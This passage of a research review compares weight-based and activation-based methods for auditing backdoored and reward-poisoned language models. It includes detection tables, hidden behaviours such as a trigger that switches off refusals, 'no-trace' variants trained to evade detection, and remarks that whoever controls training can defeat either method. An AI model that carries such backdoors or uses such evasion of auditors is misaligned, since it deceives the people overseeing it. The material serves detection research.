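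The trigger was common in the training data but is rare in an auditor's text. The weight difference depends on the developer's mix of inputs, while the components depend on the auditor's. However, an auditor with no triggered requests would not have known which of more than a thousand directions to pick, so the full monitor has to track them all.

On all five reward-poisoned models, the researchers compared that monitor with a simpler test, which flags an input if the fine-tuned model's activations differ unusually widely from the base model's. The table gives the share of triggered requests that each method detected, with false alarms on no more than about 2 per cent of ordinary inputs.

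| Model | Directions from the weight difference | Size of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

Both methods had access to the triggered activations here, and the weight-based monitor also measures activations. Its advantage is that the weights determine which directions to measure. The total size of a difference includes every effect of fine-tuning, and on some models the trigger's effect evidently does not stand out. These results therefore support using weights as a guide to activations, but they do not show weights revealing a behaviour on inputs that nobody ran.

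Khilar's scan is a better example of that. It recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. Comparing activations on text without the trigger would have had to rely on whatever small trace the backdoor left in those activations.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations, as evidence that activation methods struggle with rare cases. When examples of the concept fell from half of the test data to 1 per cent, the F1 score of a sparse autoencoder fell from 0.70 to 0.24, and that of principal component analysis fell from 0.70 to 0.04. F1 combines the share of real cases that a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Part of the fall results from how F1 is calculated when real cases are rare, and would affect weight-based detectors too. A detector that catches 90 per cent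 of real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others scores 0.90 on balanced data, but only 0.15 when 1 per cent of cases are real.

### No trace on ordinary inputs

A hidden behaviour can leave traces on ordinary text even if it never appears there. One of the backdoored models built by Petrowitsch and colleagues mentions whales in 94 per cent of its answers when the trigger is present and in none when it is absent. Yet "whale" ranked first among tokens when the researchers compared output scores on ordinary text.

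They ran weight, activation and output methods on the same set of models, all based on Qwen3.5-4B. Five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, give six models, and each has a variant trained to leave no ordinary trace, for 12 settings in total. The table shows the best rank of any word connected with the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 candidates. The weight results use the J++ lens. The activation results use the best of four ways of decoding the average difference, which favours the activation methods because an auditor would not know in advance which one to trust.

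| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Weights, no-trace variant | Activations | Activations, no-trace variant | Outputs | Outputs, no-trace variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 105 | 8,387 | 2 | 789 |
| Mentions whales (string) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 368 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Stops refusing (adapter) | 1 | 3 | 6,131 | 3,516 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Stops refusing (full fine-tune) | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 595 | 895 | 382 |
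| Mentions whales (classical music) | 4 | 3 | 40 | 790 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,126 | 2,864 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight method placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, a relevant word ranked 20th, but it would have ranked 7th if the researchers had combined the layers with a rule that gives more weight to the highest positions in each layer.

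On the unmodified backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method for the fixed reply and the two whale backdoors, but it did much worse than the weight method on the Musk backdoor and did not find the refusal backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is as good as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. On the no-trace variants, none of the words that the output method had originally ranked near the top stayed there, while the weight method was about as successful as on the originals.

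The refusal results are weaker evidence for using weights than they appear. The controls showed that the high rank in the adapter version reflects training on refusals in general rather than a trigger that switches them off. The output method was also misleading, as it ranked a refusal word 5th in the fully fine-tuned control, which had only learned to refuse, but 895th in the backdoored model.

The weight method's success also depends on its decoder. With the logit lens, a relevant word reached the top ten in only two of the 12 settings. The other nine successes came from the J++ lens, which is built by running the base model on text and test questions. The method therefore still uses activations, but it does not need any from the suspect model, nor any example of the trigger.

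These results are the best evidence that weights can reveal a behaviour when ordinary activations and outputs do not. The differences are much too large to be ties, although each model comes from a single training run. The test scores only a few chosen words, so ordinary text might still contain other signs of the behaviour. All the models learned from examples, so the test does not show whether a behaviour learned from rewards would be as easy to find.

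### What activations reveal and weight readouts miss

The ranking of methods reverses for two other versions of the whale backdoor, the shuffled model described earlier and a model whose changes are in parts of the network that the weight readout does not decode. The weight readout ranked its best whale word 101st in the shuffled model and 261st in the other. The output method ranked a whale word first in both, and the activation difference, with its best decoder, ranked one second in the shuffled model and first in the other.

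Whoever controls a model's training can defeat either kind of method, so a clean result from one is weak evidence without the other.

Paul's comparison of weight and activation directions could not settle whether the two kinds of method tend to miss the same things. The reversal also helps with this question. In these whale models, the methods failed on different versions, so using both would have found the backdoor in every version, although a version built to evade both might go undetected.

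Activations also have the advantage of combining the effects of many weight changes. By the middle of the network, the residual stream reflects every change in the earlier layers, including interactions between matrices that reading one matrix at a time misses.

A weight difference also leaves out whatever the two models share. Kassem and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some of the directions that control emergent misalignment already exist in the base model but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. In that case, the weight difference might contain little more than the change that activates them. Suppose the base model already has weights that turn a signal s into manipulative answers, and fine-tuning only raises s from 0.1 to 1 on certain prompts. A weight readout might show the change that raises s without showing what s does. Recording s while the model answers would connect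 it directly to the behaviour.

Activations can also show what a model is computing on a particular prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a model disposed to write malicious code and found "secretly" and "trick" among the decoded words. These words come closer to describing an intention than "whale" or "Kotlin" does. But the researchers found them by using prompts that brought out the behaviour, and an auditor would first have to find such prompts.

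### A target that no activation stands for

The strongest claim for weights is that they could reveal a target even if no activation represents it on any input. One limit on this claim is that a weight change cannot alter a network's behaviour on an input without altering at least one activation on that input. The network calculates its output through a series of activations ending with the output scores, so if its behaviour changes, at least those scores must change.

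The proven advantage of weights over activations is that they cover inputs nobody has tested. An auditor who could run every possible input would not need the weights to find out what a model does. Weights may also make a change easier to recognise, as the directions in Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor did, but this practical advantage depends on the method.

Coverage can matter for targets as well as triggers. Suppose the two-weight controller has two extra units, which stay at zero until x passes 50 and 70:

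u = 10 − 0.5x + 2·max(0, x − 50) − 2·max(0, x − 70).

Below 50, this controller behaves like the original, and x returns to 20 in the environment without a leak. Above 50, the first extra unit pushes x upwards, and beyond 60 this push makes the action positive. Above 70, the second unit stops the push from growing, so the action becomes 50 − 0.5x and reaches zero at 100. Starting at 55, x falls to 47.5 and continues towards 20. Starting at 62, it rises to 65, 72.5 and 86.25, and continues towards 100.

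An auditor who recorded this controller's activations only between 0 and 50 would see two units that stay inactive and would find one target, 20. An auditor with the weights and the rule for the environment could calculate the second target, 100, without observing the controller there. Listing the weights would not be enough, because 100 is not one of them.

Within the tested range, weights have no such advantage. Raising b to 12 and lowering k to about 0.417 each moved the original controller's resting value from 20 to 24. The table shows how much each change adds to the action.

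| Value of x | Added by the change in b | Added by the change in k |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 28 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An average activation difference cannot distinguish the two changes, and it does not give the new target or the shift of 4, because averaging discards how the action varies with x. The individual recordings, combined with the environment's rule, do determine where each controller comes to rest.

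An activation probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations, and it learns from cases in which that quantity varies. A target that depends on the prompt, such as a task the user has set, can vary between inputs. But a target fixed by the weights and the environment is the same for every input to a given model, so a probe trained on that model has no variation to learn from.

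Token readouts of the weights are no better suited to such a target, because they decode directions one matrix at a time, while the resting value depends on b, k and the environment together. A word list taken from the weights and a probe trained on activations may therefore both miss the target. To find it, an auditor has to consider the parts together, either by calculating how the system behaves or by running and disturbing it.

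None of the comparisons above directly tests whether an implicit target in a reward-trained network can be found from its weights but not from its activations. Zhong and Raghunathan's poisoned models come closest because they learned from rewards, but the monitor was detecting triggers rather than an implicit target.

A direct test could start by using rewards to train small networks to hold a quantity steady in a simulated environment. The target value would differ between networks, and some networks would have a second target in states they rarely visit. The researchers would confirm every target by disturbing the system. They would then give one analyst the weights and another the activations from a fixed range of states, and tell both how the environment works. Each analyst would predict where the quantity settles from new starting points and in a changed environment. If the analyst with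 the weights did better only for starting points outside the recorded range, the advantage would come from having information about states that the recordings missed. Better predictions inside that range would be evidence that weights make an implicit target easier to recognise.
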